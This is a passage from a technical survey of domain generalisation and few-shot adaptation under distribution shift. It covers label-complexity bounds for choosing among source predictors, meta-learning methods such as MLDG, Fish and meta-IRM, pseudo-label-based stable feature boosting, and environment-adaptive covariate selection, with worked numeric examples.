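| 20% | 5 points | 13 | 556 |

Even with 49 labels, the expected lead is only two standard errors, so the observed lead falls short of that in about half of samples. Reaching two standard errors in four out of five samples takes about 100 labels.

A learner can benefit from fewer labels than that. If it picks whichever of the two rules is right more often, breaking ties at random, it picks reversed colour 72% of the time with five labels and 98% of the time with 50. Its average accuracy with five labels is 86%, compared with 75% for shape. More evidence is still useful because the target might be a different one. In the earlier example where colour is useless, five labels wrongly favour a colour rule in 23% of samples, but 50 labels do so in fewer than 1%.

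### Risk margins

One rule's lead over another is an example of a risk margin, the gap in target risk between a candidate predictor and the best candidate. Kostin and colleagues work out how many target labels a learner needs for a given margin in linear regression with squared error, when source data are plentiful and target labels are few. Their method is supervised adaptation rather than meta-learning, because it pools the source environments and has no outer loop to train the adaptation step. But a meta-trained model must also use its target labels to decide which of several patterns holds in the new environment, so the same statistical limit applies.

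A small example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose every patient has exactly one of two signs, and in the training hospitals 55% of patients with either sign are ill. In the new hospital, the rate is still 55% for the first sign but 50% for the second. If illness is coded as $+1$ and health as $-1$, the average label there is 0.1 for the first sign and 0 for the second. One candidate predictor relies on the first sign, so it predicts 0.1 for patients who have it and 0 for the others. The other candidate relies on the second sign and does the reverse. The first candidate predicts the average labels exactly, while the second is off by 0.1 for every patient, so the margin is $0.1^2 = 0.01$.

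Choosing between them amounts to distinguishing a coin that lands heads 55% of the time from a fair coin. The average of $n$ labels has an error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so detecting a difference of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 labels. More generally, a margin of $\Delta$ in squared error corresponds to a difference of $\sqrt{\Delta}$ in the predictions, which takes on the order of $1/\Delta$ labels to detect.

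Kostin and colleagues turn this construction into a lower bound. If the number of target labels $n_Q$ is at most $3/(28\Delta)$, then for any algorithm there is a target in which its excess risk is at least $\Delta/8$, with probability at least $3/8$. Unlimited source data does not help, because both signs look equally good in the source. In the example, the bound applies to any algorithm with ten labels or fewer. A similar construction covers algorithms that must output one of the two candidates. With at most $1/(16\Delta)$ labels, they return the worse candidate with probability at least $7/16$, close to the $1/2$ of random guessing.

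These are worst-case results. If the first sign nearly always remained informative in training, a meta-learner can need far fewer labels in most new hospitals, though it will need more in the rare hospital where the sign is uninformative. A small margin also does limited harm, because the wrong candidate is worse by only $\Delta$.

### How the procedure chooses

The procedure that Kostin and colleagues propose starts with a collection of feature sets that might be invariant. The collection may come from knowledge of what causes the label, or from the tests that invariant causal prediction runs on the source environments. Without either, it can contain all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features. The full set is always included as well, in case the shift turns out to be harmless. The procedure then has five steps:

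1. Fit a linear predictor to the source data for each feature set, and split the target labels into two halves.
2. Fit another linear predictor to the first half of the target labels alone.
3. Discard each source predictor whose outputs differ from the target-only predictor's by more than $C_1\,(d+\log(1/\alpha))/n_Q$ in mean square on the target inputs. If none is left, return the target-only predictor.
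4. On the second half, form a weighted average of the remaining $M$ predictors that favours those with low error. Discard any whose outputs differ from this average by more than $C_2\,(\log M+\log(1/\alpha))/n_Q$ in mean square.
5. Repeat step 4 until it discards nothing more, then return the average. If a round would discard every predictor, return the one closest to the average.

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted probability of failure, and the user must set the constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. The threshold in step 3 is about the size of the target-only predictor's error, so a source predictor beyond this threshold is probably worse than the target-only predictor.

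Step 4 averages the predictors because averaging has a better general guarantee than selection. The best averaging methods come within about $\log M / n_Q$ of the best candidate's risk, whereas picking the candidate with the lowest error guarantees only $\sqrt{\log M / n_Q}$. Ignoring constants, these gaps are 0.012 and 0.11 with 512 candidates and 500 labels. The advantage is smaller when the best candidate is nearly optimal, because the noise in comparing two candidates then shrinks along with the margin, so selection also needs only about $\log M/\Delta$ labels.

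### The upper bound and negative transfer

Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the excess risk of the best candidate. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the excess risk of the procedure's output $\tilde h$ satisfies

$$\mathcal{E}_Q(\tilde h) \;\le\; \min\Big\{\, C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\alpha)}{n_Q},\;\; \varepsilon^* + \Delta_{\max} + 3\,r(n_P) \Big\}.$$

The term $r(n_P)$ is the error from having only $n_P$ source examples, and it shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n_P}$. $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest margin the procedure cannot reliably detect. If the best candidate is nearly optimal and source data is plentiful, $\Delta_{\max}$ is at most of order $\log M/n_Q$, where $M$ is the number of candidates that survive step 3. Once every wrong candidate's margin exceeds that level, $\Delta_{\max}$ is zero and the output is as good as the best candidate. With two candidates, reaching this point takes on the order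 of $1/\Delta$ labels, where $\Delta$ is the wrong candidate's margin, and this matches the lower bound. Kostin and colleagues leave open whether the factor $\log M$ is necessary for larger collections.

The bound holds only above a minimum sample of order $d\log(d/\alpha)$. With 100 features and a 5% probability of failure, that is about 760 labels, ignoring constants, and it doesn't depend on how good the best candidate is. Training on the target alone needs about $d/\varepsilon$ labels for an excess risk of $\varepsilon$. If the noise has variance 1, that is 10,000 labels for an excess risk of 0.01 and 100,000 for 0.001. The method is therefore "few-shot" only relative to training on the target alone, and the bound gives no guarantee for a hospital with ten diagnosed scans and 100 features.

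Most of the labels in the minimum are needed to compare the candidates with a target-only predictor, which has $d$ weights to estimate. A learner that only averages a fixed list of candidates doesn't need those labels, but it is exposed to negative transfer, which means doing worse by using source data than by training on the target samples alone. If every source predictor is bad in the target, every choice among them is also bad, no matter how many labels the learner has.

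The first term in the bound protects against this because it is the rate at which target-only training improves. However, it protects only the rate, not every individual case. With the smallest $C_1$ the theorem allows, the constant $C$ is 18 times the corresponding constant for target-only regression, so a source predictor can pass step 3 and still be noticeably worse than target-only regression. As labels accumulate, the threshold tightens and excludes such a predictor.

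Colored MNIST shows why the fallback matters. Any source predictor that uses colour gives it the wrong sign for the target, so none of the candidates follows the reversed colour rule. Selecting among them could achieve at most the 75% accuracy available from shape, and only training on target labels can reach 90%.

Causal knowledge helps by shortening the list of candidate subsets. If all $2^d$ subsets survive step 3, $\log M$ is about $0.69\,d$, and the bound on the averaging error has the same order as the bound for target-only training. Even complete causal knowledge may not shorten the list much. Kostin and colleagues construct a case in which all features but one are causes, only the remaining feature's mechanism can change, and the learner knows all this. At least $2^{d-1}+1$ subsets could still be the best choice in some target.

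### An example with four features

Kostin and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a simplified model of a disease that has two causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two symptoms, $X_3$ and $X_4$:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + U_Y, \qquad X_3 = Y + U_3, \qquad X_4 = Y + U_4.$$

The causes and noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. In the target, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each shift up by an extra $t$, while the mechanism behind $X_4$ stays the same.

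Predicting from the two causes alone leaves only the noise $U_Y$, so the risk is 1 at any shift. Adding the stable symptom $X_4$ halves the risk to $1/2$, also at any shift. This is the best invariant predictor, even though $X_4$ is not a cause. The full source predictor, $(X_1+X_2+X_3+X_4)/3$, has a risk of $1/3$ in the source. In the target, the shift in $X_3$ moves every prediction by $t/3$, so the risk becomes $1/3 + t^2/9$. The full source predictor and the best invariant predictor have equal risk when $t^2/9 = 1/6$, or $t \approx 1.22$.

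| Shift $t$ | Causes only | Best invariant predictor | Full source predictor | Margin between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 1.22 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.11 | 1.61 |

The source environments may not reveal that $X_3$ can shift. Suppose there are two, and they differ only in the average of $X_1$. The relation between $Y$ and all four features together is then the same in both, so the full source predictor satisfies IRM's constraint. IRM returns this predictor because it has the lowest risk of any that satisfy the constraint. V-REx returns it too, because its risk is $1/3$ in both environments and the variance penalty is zero. Minimising the highest training risk also gives the same predictor. For all three methods, the risk in the target therefore grows without bound as $t$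 grows.

Invariant causal prediction also fails, but for a different reason. All eight feature sets that contain $X_1$ pass its test, and $X_1$ is the only feature they share. The method correctly identifies $X_1$ as a cause, but a predictor that uses only $X_1$ has a risk of $2 + t^2$ because it does not account for the shift in $X_2$. The eight sets are still useful as candidates, since they include the best invariant set.

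Kostin and colleagues ran their procedure 3,000 times with 1,000 source examples and either four or eight target labels. They tested three lists of candidates: one with the best invariant set and the full set, one with the eight sets that pass the invariance test, and one with all 16 subsets. When the shift was small, the procedure followed the full source predictor with every list. When the shift was large, the median risk settled at the invariant predictor's $1/2$ with every list, even with four labels. At intermediate shifts, four labels were too few to rule out the unstable candidates, so the procedure did worse than the best invariant predictor, generally by more when the list was longer. Eight labels made this gap much smaller.

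The full source predictor's errors explain the pattern. In the target, they average $t/3$ in one direction, with a standard deviation of 0.58. With four labels, the standard error of the average is 0.29. A shift of 1.5 then produces a bias of 0.5, or 1.7 standard errors, which is easy to miss, while a shift of 4 produces a bias of 4.6 standard errors. With eight labels, the biases are 2.4 and 6.5 standard errors. Kostin and colleagues prove the general version for linear models with additive shifts. Apart from rare coincidences, the risk of every non-invariant candidate grows as $t^2$, so the number of labels needed to reject it falls as $1/t^2$, down to the minimum sample.

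Some of the simulation's label counts fall below that minimum. For four features and a 5% probability of failure, $d\log(d/\alpha)$ is already 17.5, so the bound does not apply with four or eight labels.

In this example, a learner can make better use of four labels than choosing among source predictors. Because the shift adds a constant to every prediction, the learner could keep the full source predictor and subtract its average error on the labelled samples. With $n_Q$ labels, the expected risk would be $\tfrac13(1+1/n_Q)$, whatever the size of the shift. This is 0.42 with four labels and 0.38 with eight, both lower than the risk of the best invariant predictor. The correction works only because the shift is a constant, and it would not repair a feature whose relation to the label had reversed. Still, a learner designed for the kind of change expected can gain more from a few labels than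 one that only selects features.

### Tests on sensors, genes and images

Kostin and colleagues tested the procedure on three prediction problems from real systems. Two use a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a lamp, polarising filters and sensors whose causal relations are known. In the first test, the models predicted one sensor's reading from the others, using three source environments with 10,000 samples each. On 6,000 held-out target samples, averaged over 50 runs, the pooled source model had the largest error. Invariant causal prediction and anchor regression, which penalises differences between environments in the model's average error, both did better. The new procedure had low error with few labels, and as labels accumulated it began to outperform picking the candidate with the lowest error.

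In the second light-tunnel test, models predicted the lamp's brightness from photographs, each of which a frozen image model had converted to 512 numbers. The 21 candidates came from applying ERM, IRM and a worst-case method to each of the seven combinations of three source environments. When trained on all three environments, the methods produced very similar models with high error in the target, much as in the four-feature example. Picking the candidate with the lowest error led to negative transfer, even though a target-only model was also an option. Of the methods that used target labels, only the new procedure moved successfully from the best candidate's error to that of target-only training as the number of labels grew. This result comes from only five runs.

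The third test predicted the activity of one gene from nine others, using 5 to 60 target labels. Invariant causal prediction rejected every feature set, probably because many unmeasured genes influence the measured ones. The procedure therefore had to start from all 512 subsets, without any causal knowledge to narrow them down. The test was small, with 20 runs and 62 held-out samples, but it shows that real data may not yield a shortlist of invariant predictors.

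The choice of targets in the experiments favours the procedure. The gene test used the environment with the largest shift as its target, and the first light-tunnel target also had a strong shift. Large shifts create large margins, and in theory a few labels help most when margins are large. Kostin and colleagues also departed from the theorem by estimating $C_1$ and $C_2$ from the target data instead of fixing them at values that the proof allows. They report that this worked best in practice.

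### Patients instead of labels

Hospital data gives a better idea of how many target labels are needed in practice. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) combines nine intensive-care databases with about 400,000 patients from three continents. Its models predict kidney injury, circulatory failure, and blood levels of creatinine and lactate. For each target database, it compares three options as the number of local patients grows: a model trained only on the other databases, the same model refitted to local patients, and a model trained only on local patients.

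Each option was best over some range of local patient numbers. With very few local patients, refitting did not improve on the external model. With more, refitting was best, until there were enough local patients that the external data stopped helping. Refitting here is a simple form of fine-tuning. It keeps the structure of the external model's decision trees but moves the predicted value at the end of each branch towards the local average.

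For five of the six main databases, a model trained only on local data needed roughly 1,500 to 15,000 patients to match one trained on external data. External data gave no further benefit beyond about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. At a Chinese children's hospital, the local model needed only about 100 patients to match the external one in predicting creatinine or lactate. Each patient supplies several labels, so those 100 patients correspond to about 230 creatinine labels or 1,000 lactate labels, although labels from the same patient are not independent.

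Londschien and colleagues used anchor regression and a version of it for decision trees, which encourage invariance through an adjustable penalty on differences between databases. The penalty reduced the squared error for creatinine by only about 1% in several databases and 3% at the children's hospital, but even a small gain in accuracy can save many labels. In the databases where the saving was largest, a local model needed about twice as many patients to match an external model trained with the penalty as to match one trained without it. However, these figures use the best penalty strength in hindsight. Cross-validation on the main databases usually chose a strength that was too low for the most unusual targets, and a hospital would need local labels to choose better.

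### When no feature set is invariant

The linear analysis assumes that each candidate is a source predictor restricted to certain features. But source data can be useful even if no such predictor works in the target. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with three digits as inputs. In the source, the label is the last digit of $X_1 - X_2$ after occasional noise is added. In the target, $X_3$ replaces $X_1$. No set of features has the same relation to the label in both environments, so there is no invariant predictor. The label still comes from subtraction in both, so a learner that knows which inputs to subtract in the target needs no target labels.

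If the learner doesn't know which two inputs matter, it has only six ordered pairs to try. The right pair predicts the label correctly 91% of the time. If the digits are random, a wrong pair is correct about 10% of the time, and a few target labels will usually identify the right one. To learn the rule from target labels alone, the learner would have to estimate the label for each of 100 combinations of two digits, even if it knew which two mattered.

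Jalaldoust and Bareinboim extend this to targets that combine several operations learned from the source, as when a program finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated comparison and subtraction. For a combination of $T$ steps, the extra error from having to discover the arrangement is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{T^3 \log T}{n_Q}}.$$

The number of labels therefore has to grow roughly as the cube of the number of steps. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, 1,000 labels would be enough for about ten steps. The analysis assumes that all variables take finitely many values, that every combination of values can occur, and that there are no unobserved common causes. If none of the operations learned from the source matches the one that produces the target label, the learner has to estimate that operation from target labels, and the source data does not reduce the number of labels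 it needs.

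## Methods that combine invariance and adaptation

The method of Kostin and colleagues requires target labels to choose among source predictors, but other methods combine invariance and adaptation without them. MLDG, Fish and meta-IRM train a model in episodes, as meta-learning does, and then keep it fixed in the target environment. Stable feature boosting and environment-adaptive covariate selection change the predictor in the target environment using only unlabelled inputs, and they keep part of it fixed as a base.

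### A step on some environments, a test on others

Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, introduced MLDG, short for meta-learning domain generalisation. Each training iteration has four steps:

1. Split the training environments into two groups.
2. Compute the average loss $F(\theta)$ on the first group, and take a trial step to $\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla F(\theta)$.
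3. Compute the average loss $G(\theta')$ on the second group.
4. Adjust the original weights $\theta$ to reduce $F(\theta) + \beta\, G(\theta')$.

Unlike MAML, MLDG tests each gradient step on environments that were not used to compute it, and the trained model predicts in the target environment without taking any further steps.

For a small $\alpha$, a first-order expansion shows what this objective rewards. Since $G(\theta - \alpha\nabla F) \approx G(\theta) - \alpha\, \nabla F \cdot \nabla G$, step 4 approximately minimises

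$$F(\theta) + \beta\, G(\theta) - \alpha\beta\, \nabla F(\theta)\cdot\nabla G(\theta).$$

The first two terms are ordinary pooled training. The third term is lower when the gradients of the two groups of hospitals point the same way, in which case a change that helps one group also helps the other.

On PACS, Li and colleagues trained on three of the four image styles and tested on the fourth. MLDG averaged 70.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for pooled training. Setting $\alpha$ to zero, which removes only the trial step, gave 67.9%, so most of the gain comes from that step. Accuracy rose most on sketches, the hardest style, from 53.1% to 59.0%. The same procedure works for reinforcement learning. After training on six pole lengths, a controller balanced poles of three new lengths for an average of 165 steps out of 200, compared with 97 after pooled training, although the pooled result varied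 widely between runs.

However, agreement between gradients isn't the same as invariance. In the earlier example with losses $\theta^2$ and $3(\theta-4)^2$, the two gradients have opposite signs everywhere between 0 and 4. If each environment takes both roles in turn, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, MLDG settles at $\theta = 3.39$, compared with 3 for ERM. It reduces the conflict by moving towards the second environment's optimum, where that environment's gradient vanishes. This solution isn't invariant, because no value of $\theta$ minimises both losses. The total loss without adaptation is also higher than for ERM, at 12.6 compared with 12.0.

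### Matching gradients directly

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, include the inner product of the environments' gradients directly in the training objective. With two environments, whose gradients are $g_1$ and $g_2$, they minimise the average loss minus $\gamma\, g_1 \cdot g_2$, where $\gamma$ is a weight. Doing this exactly requires second derivatives. Their algorithm, Fish, avoids them by copying the weights, updating the copy with one gradient step on a batch from each environment in random order, and then moving the original weights part of the way towards the copy.

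Fish is the same as Reptile except that each step uses a different environment, which encourages agreement between environments instead of within one. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the limit of small steps, subtracting the ERM gradient from Fish's average update leaves a vector that points in the direction that increases the gradient product.

A small artificial problem illustrates how Fish differs from ERM. Half the examples have no active features and label 0. Another 40% have label 1 and show both a shared feature and one specific to their environment. The remaining 10% show only the shared feature, and 30% of these have label 1. ERM relies on the specific features, so its accuracy is 97% in training but 57% in a new environment, where those features are absent. Fish reaches 93% in both, the best that the shared feature allows. A feature that occurs in only one training environment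 has a zero gradient in the other, so it adds nothing to the inner product of gradients that Fish maximizes.

Colored MNIST is different because colour predicts the label in the same direction in both training environments. With label, shape and colour coded as $+1$ or $-1$ and half the squared error as the loss, the gradients at zero weights for shape and colour, in that order, are $(-0.5, -0.8)$ in one environment and $(-0.5, -0.6)$ in the other. Colour contributes 0.48 of their dot product of 0.73 and shape contributes 0.25, so early in training the two gradients agree more on colour than on shape.

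The raw product also rewards large gradients, which occur where the model fits badly. In this example, any $\gamma$ large enough to make the shape rule score better than ERM's solution makes predicting zero for every image score better than both. Shi and colleagues normalise the product when they optimise it directly, to keep training stable. This removes the reward for large gradients, but the gradients for colour's weight still point the same way across environments until that weight is close to the best value for one of them.

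Researchers also disagree about whether Fish aligns gradients in practice. Shi and colleagues report that the normalised product rises during training with Fish and falls with ERM. In *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured the angles between each method's updates and the gradients of individual environments on Colored MNIST and PACS. Fish's angles fluctuated considerably, and it was not significantly better than ERM. Do and colleagues attribute this to training on environments one after another. Their method instead trains on each environment separately from the same starting point, then combines the resulting changes with learned weights, staying within a fixed distance of the average that ERM would use.

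### Different environments in the inner and outer loops

Meta-IRM uses a similar split to pursue IRM's original goal, a single classifier that is optimal in every environment. Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, take a gradient step on environment $i$ to get weights $\theta'_i$, then measure the loss of those weights in the other environments. The outer loop minimises

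$$\sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} R^{j}(\theta'_i) + \lambda\, \sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all these losses. The second term resembles V-REx's penalty on unequal risks, but it applies to the losses after the inner step. As with MLDG, the final model uses $\theta$ without adapting it.

The table gives the method's accuracy on Colored MNIST, averaged over ten runs, along with versions that lack one of its parts.

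| Method | 90% agreement, as in training | Target, 10% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.6% | 16.4% |
| IRMv1 | 71.4% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.6% |
| Meta-IRM | 70.9% | 70.4% |
| Meta-IRM without $\sigma$ | 73.0% | 64.2% |
| Meta-IRM without second derivatives | 62.6% | 59.1% |
| Meta-IRM with the same environment in both loops | 89.3% | 13.6% |

If both loops use the same environment, meta-IRM reduces to ordinary meta-learning and relies on colour as much as ERM does. Meta-IRM leads V-REx by less than two percentage points with the full dataset, but the lead grows when data is scarce. With half as many training images, meta-IRM scored 68.3% in the target environment, V-REx 61.3% and IRMv1 58.5%.

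Bae and colleagues also added a second unstable feature, a small patch in the corner of the image. In one training environment, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and the patch 80%. In the other, these rates are swapped. In the target environment, each feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. IRMv1 and V-REx scored about 13% in the target and meta-IRM scored 54.5%, which Bae and colleagues count as a success. But meta-IRM scored only 57–58% in environments like those in training, where classifying by shape would give 75%, so it had learned little about any of the features.

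A method that looks only for invariance could not do well here. Because the rates are swapped, the number of features (colour and patch) that agree with the label has the same distribution in both training environments. A rule that gives the two features equal weight therefore looks perfectly stable. Rosenfeld and colleagues identified this problem for IRM when there are no more environments than unstable features.

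Transfer risk minimisation, which Yilun Xu and Tommi Jaakkola proposed in 2021, applies the same cross-environment test to the classifier alone. It looks for features on which the best classifier for one training environment also has a low loss in the others. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\min_\Phi \sum_{e \neq e'} R^{e}(w_{e'} \circ \Phi),$$

where $w_{e'}$ is the best classifier for environment $e'$ on the features $\Phi$. The criterion works if unstable features transfer badly between the training environments, and fails if those environments are too similar. In the linear version of Colored MNIST, a classifier fitted to colour in one training environment has an average loss of 0.27 in the other, while one fitted to shape has a loss of 0.375. The simplified criterion would therefore keep colour. Meta-IRM's success on this dataset presumably owes something to its other parts,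 such as $\sigma$ and a rule that stops training once the validation losses are nearly equal across environments.

### Stable predictions as provisional labels

On Colored MNIST, invariance-based methods can reach at most 75% accuracy because they rely only on shape. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* introduces stable feature boosting, which first trains a predictor on stable features and then uses its predictions to relearn how to use the unstable ones.

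In training, the method learns two sets of features, $X_S$ and $X_U$. An invariance penalty such as IRM's keeps the relation between $X_S$ and the label stable. A second penalty encourages $X_S$ and $X_U$ to be independent of each other given the label. The researchers then calibrate the stable predictor, so that among cases to which it gives a probability of 75%, about 75% have that label. Adaptation to the target takes four steps:

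1. Use the stable predictor to give each unlabelled target input a pseudo-label $\hat Y$, a provisional label equal to 1 with the predicted probability.
2. Fit a classifier that predicts the pseudo-label from $X_U$ alone.
3. Correct its output for the pseudo-labels' errors.
4. Combine the corrected output with the stable prediction.

The correction depends on how often the pseudo-labels are right. If $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ are their accuracies on inputs whose true labels are 0 and 1, then

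$$P(Y=1 \mid X_U) = \frac{P(\hat Y = 1 \mid X_U) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}.$$

A calibrated stable predictor supplies both accuracies without true labels. In Colored MNIST, for example, it assigns 75% probability to the label indicated by each image's shape. A pseudo-label drawn with that probability matches the true label $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of the time.

In the target, 90% of green images have label 1. Their pseudo-labels are 1 only $0.625 \times 0.9 + 0.375 \times 0.1 = 60\%$ of the time, and the correction recovers the true rate, $(0.60 + 0.625 - 1)/0.25 = 90\%$. The method then adds the log-odds of the shape and colour predictions and subtracts the log-odds of the label's overall frequency. Colour's odds of 9 to 1 outweigh shape's 3 to 1, so the combined prediction follows colour and accuracy reaches 90%. Without the correction, colour's odds would be only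 1.5 to 1, so the prediction would always follow shape and accuracy would stay at 75%.

The second classifier, trained on the pseudo-labels, can therefore outperform the predictor that produced them. In principle, any stable predictor that is better than chance is enough, although a weaker one requires more unlabelled inputs.

### Why the features must be independent given the label

The correction assumes that pseudo-labels are equally accurate for green and red images with the same true label. This holds if colour depends on the label but, given the label, not on the shape. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* gives an example in which the assumption fails and no method could succeed. Let $X_S$ and $X_U$ be independent coin flips. In one environment the label is 1 only when both are 1, and in another it is 1 only when $X_S = 1$ and $X_U = 0$. The unlabelled inputs have the same distribution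 in both environments, and $X_S$ has the same relation to the label. But the relation between $X_U$ and the label is reversed, and a method could not tell which relation applies without true labels.

A violation can also make the adapted model worse than the stable one. Suppose the colour in a new version of Colored MNIST matches the digit's shape 85% of the time, whatever the label. Colour then gives no information about the label beyond what shape gives, and predicts the label correctly only $0.85 \times 0.75 + 0.15 \times 0.25 = 67.5\%$ of the time. The pseudo-labels agree with colour equally often, since they also depend only on shape. The correction gives $(0.675 - 0.375)/0.25 = 1.2$, which the method caps at 1. The adapted model would then predict from colour alone, and its accuracy would fall from 75% to 67.5%.

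### Tests of stable feature boosting

On the real Colored MNIST, where colour does depend only on the label, the method works almost as well as the theory predicts. The table compares it with ERM, IRM, and versions of both that retrain all their layers on their own uncorrected predictions in the target environment.

| Method | Target, 90% agreement | Target, 50% agreement | Target, 10% agreement |
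|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.5% | 52.5% | 16.4% |
| ERM, retrained on its own predictions | 90.0% | 50.1% | 9.9% |
| IRM | 70.3% | 69.9% | 69.6% |
| IRM, retrained on its own predictions | 89.4% | 63.5% | 87.2% |
| Stable feature boosting | 90.5% | 69.2% | 88.7% |

Retraining ERM on its own predictions only reinforces the wrong colour rule. Retraining IRM works well when colour is informative in either direction, but it loses six points when colour is useless, whereas stable feature boosting loses less than one.

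Removing parts of the method shows what each contributes. In the usual target environment, with 10% agreement, the stable predictor alone had 70.6% accuracy. One round of pseudo-labels without correction raised this to 78.0%, and adding the correction and calibration raised it to 84.9%. Using each round's predictions as the next round's pseudo-labels raised accuracy to 88.7% after five rounds, compared with 89.0% when adapting with true labels. These figures depend on the initial stable predictor, and the researchers chose its settings by accuracy in the target environment, as is common on this dataset.

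They also tried a synthetic problem in which $X_S$ directly influences $X_U$, so the two are not independent given the label. Adaptation still raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%, and the researchers suggest that the method may tolerate violations of this independence assumption. However, all the variables in this problem are binary, and $X_U$ is a copy of the label with occasional errors, which is then flipped whenever $X_S$ is 1. A network that receives both inputs can undo the flip and recover a feature that is independent of $X_S$ given the label. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method works when no such feature exists.

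On PACS, where nobody knows whether the assumption holds, adaptation improved accuracy by two to three points in each of the four styles. On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, it made almost no difference. Stable feature boosting scored 90.3%, and ERM and IRM both scored 90.2%. A lower learning rate and earlier stopping had raised ERM and IRM from about 70% to 90% on this dataset. That gain is nearly as large as ICRM's 23-point lead over ERM in the study by Gupta and colleagues. The two studies used different networks, but careful tuning of ERM might have reduced that lead considerably too.

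### Deciding whether to trust a proxy

Stable feature boosting needs a stable predictor to start from, and there may not be one if some causes of the label are unobserved. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study this case. Their example has an observed cause $C_2$, an unobserved cause $C_1$, and an input $X$ that serves as a proxy for $C_1$:

$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X.$$

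The causes and noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. If the average of $C_1$ changes between environments, the average of $Y$ at any fixed values of the inputs also changes, so no set of inputs has an invariant relation to the label.

A predictor that uses only $C_2$ has an expected squared error of 2, from $C_1$ and $\varepsilon_Y$. Adding the proxy $X$ with a weight of $1/2$ reduces the error to 1.5. If the proxy becomes less reliable in the target because $\varepsilon_X$ gains extra variance $v$, this second predictor's error rises to $1.5 + v/4$, so dropping $X$ is better once $v$ exceeds 2.

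Unlabelled inputs can show when this happens. Noise in $X$ raises the variance of $X$ but not that of $C_2$. Noise in $C_2$ raises both variances by the same amount, and a shift in the average of $C_1$ affects neither variance. In this example, it is never better to drop the proxy after either of these last two changes.

Environment-adaptive covariate selection learns such a rule from the training environments (a "covariate" is an input). It fits one predictor to the pooled data for each subset of the inputs and measures each predictor's error in every training environment. It then trains a selector, such as a small decision tree, that uses a summary of an environment's unlabelled inputs to pick a predictor with low error there. In the example, the summary contains the standard deviations of $C_2$ and $X$ and their correlation. The predictors stay fixed in the target environment. On Colored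 MNIST, the method could therefore ignore colour but not reverse how a predictor uses it, which would limit accuracy to 75%.

Zuo and Wang tested the method in environments with shifts of all three types. Its average squared error was 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always keeping the proxy and 3.38 for never using it. With few training examples and very noisy labels, always keeping the proxy was better, because the selector had too little evidence to learn from. The method also can't learn when to drop a proxy if the proxy is reliable in every training environment.

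### Selection compared with full adaptation

A more flexible learner would let every coefficient depend on the summary, much as marginal transfer learning lets the whole predictor depend on the input distribution. Zuo and Wang compared their method with a linear version of this fully adaptive learner.

| Setting | Selection, error | Full adaptation, error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.11 | 1.81 |
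| Five irrelevant inputs added | 2.14 | 2.35 |
| Eight irrelevant inputs added | 2.15 | 3.02 |
| Training shifts up to half as strong as the largest test shifts | 2.11 | 2.36 |
| No shifts in training | 2.42 | 3.45 |

Full adaptation outperforms selection in the standard setting because the best weight on the proxy falls gradually as noise increases, whereas selection can only keep the proxy or drop it. But full adaptation has to learn how every coefficient varies, including those that should stay the same, and it extrapolates when the target lies outside the training range. Selection at worst uses one of its fixed predictors.

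Both patterns appear in real data. In one test, models predicted hourly bicycle rentals from four weather measurements, with each of 730 days treated as an environment. Ordinary least squares had a squared error of 35.1. Selection reduced this by 4%, to 33.8, and full adaptation reduced it by 13%, to 30.4. Invariant causal prediction accepted no set of inputs as invariant, so it predicted the same value for every hour and had an error of 47.4.

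The other test predicted income from census records, with 51 environments (US states and Puerto Rico) and 590 inputs. Least squares had an error of 0.6165, selection 0.6140 and full adaptation 0.6134. These gains are about half a percent or less, much smaller than the variation between groups of held-out states. Selection gave each input a continuous weight instead of choosing a subset, and both adaptive methods learned their own summaries. With a fixed summary of averages, standard deviations and category frequencies, full adaptation's error rose to 1.18, mainly because Alaska's summary was far outside the training range. Full adaptation had an error of 24.1 on Alaska, compared with 0.89 for selection and 0.78 for least squares.

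Some shifts defeat both approaches. Suppose extra noise with variance 4 affects either the hidden cause $C_1$ or the proxy $X$. The variance of $X$ rises by 4 in both cases, and the unlabelled inputs have exactly the same distribution. The errors of the two original predictors are very different, though:

| Source of the extra noise | Error with the proxy | Error without the proxy |
|---|---|---|
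| Hidden cause $C_1$ | 2.5 | 6 |
| Proxy $X$ | 2.5 | 2 |

No method that relies on unlabelled inputs, including ARM and ICRM, can choose correctly in both cases. Labels can distinguish the two cases because the errors of the predictor without the proxy have three times the variance in the first case. With ten labelled samples, the size of those errors alone would identify the right case almost 90% of the time.

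## How the approaches compare across benchmark shifts

When researchers test ERM, invariance-based training and meta-learning under the same conditions, without labelled target samples, accuracies usually differ by only a few percentage points. Larger differences can appear when an unstable feature's correlation with the label reverses in the target environment, but their size depends on how the researchers choose each method's settings.

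### The DomainBed protocol

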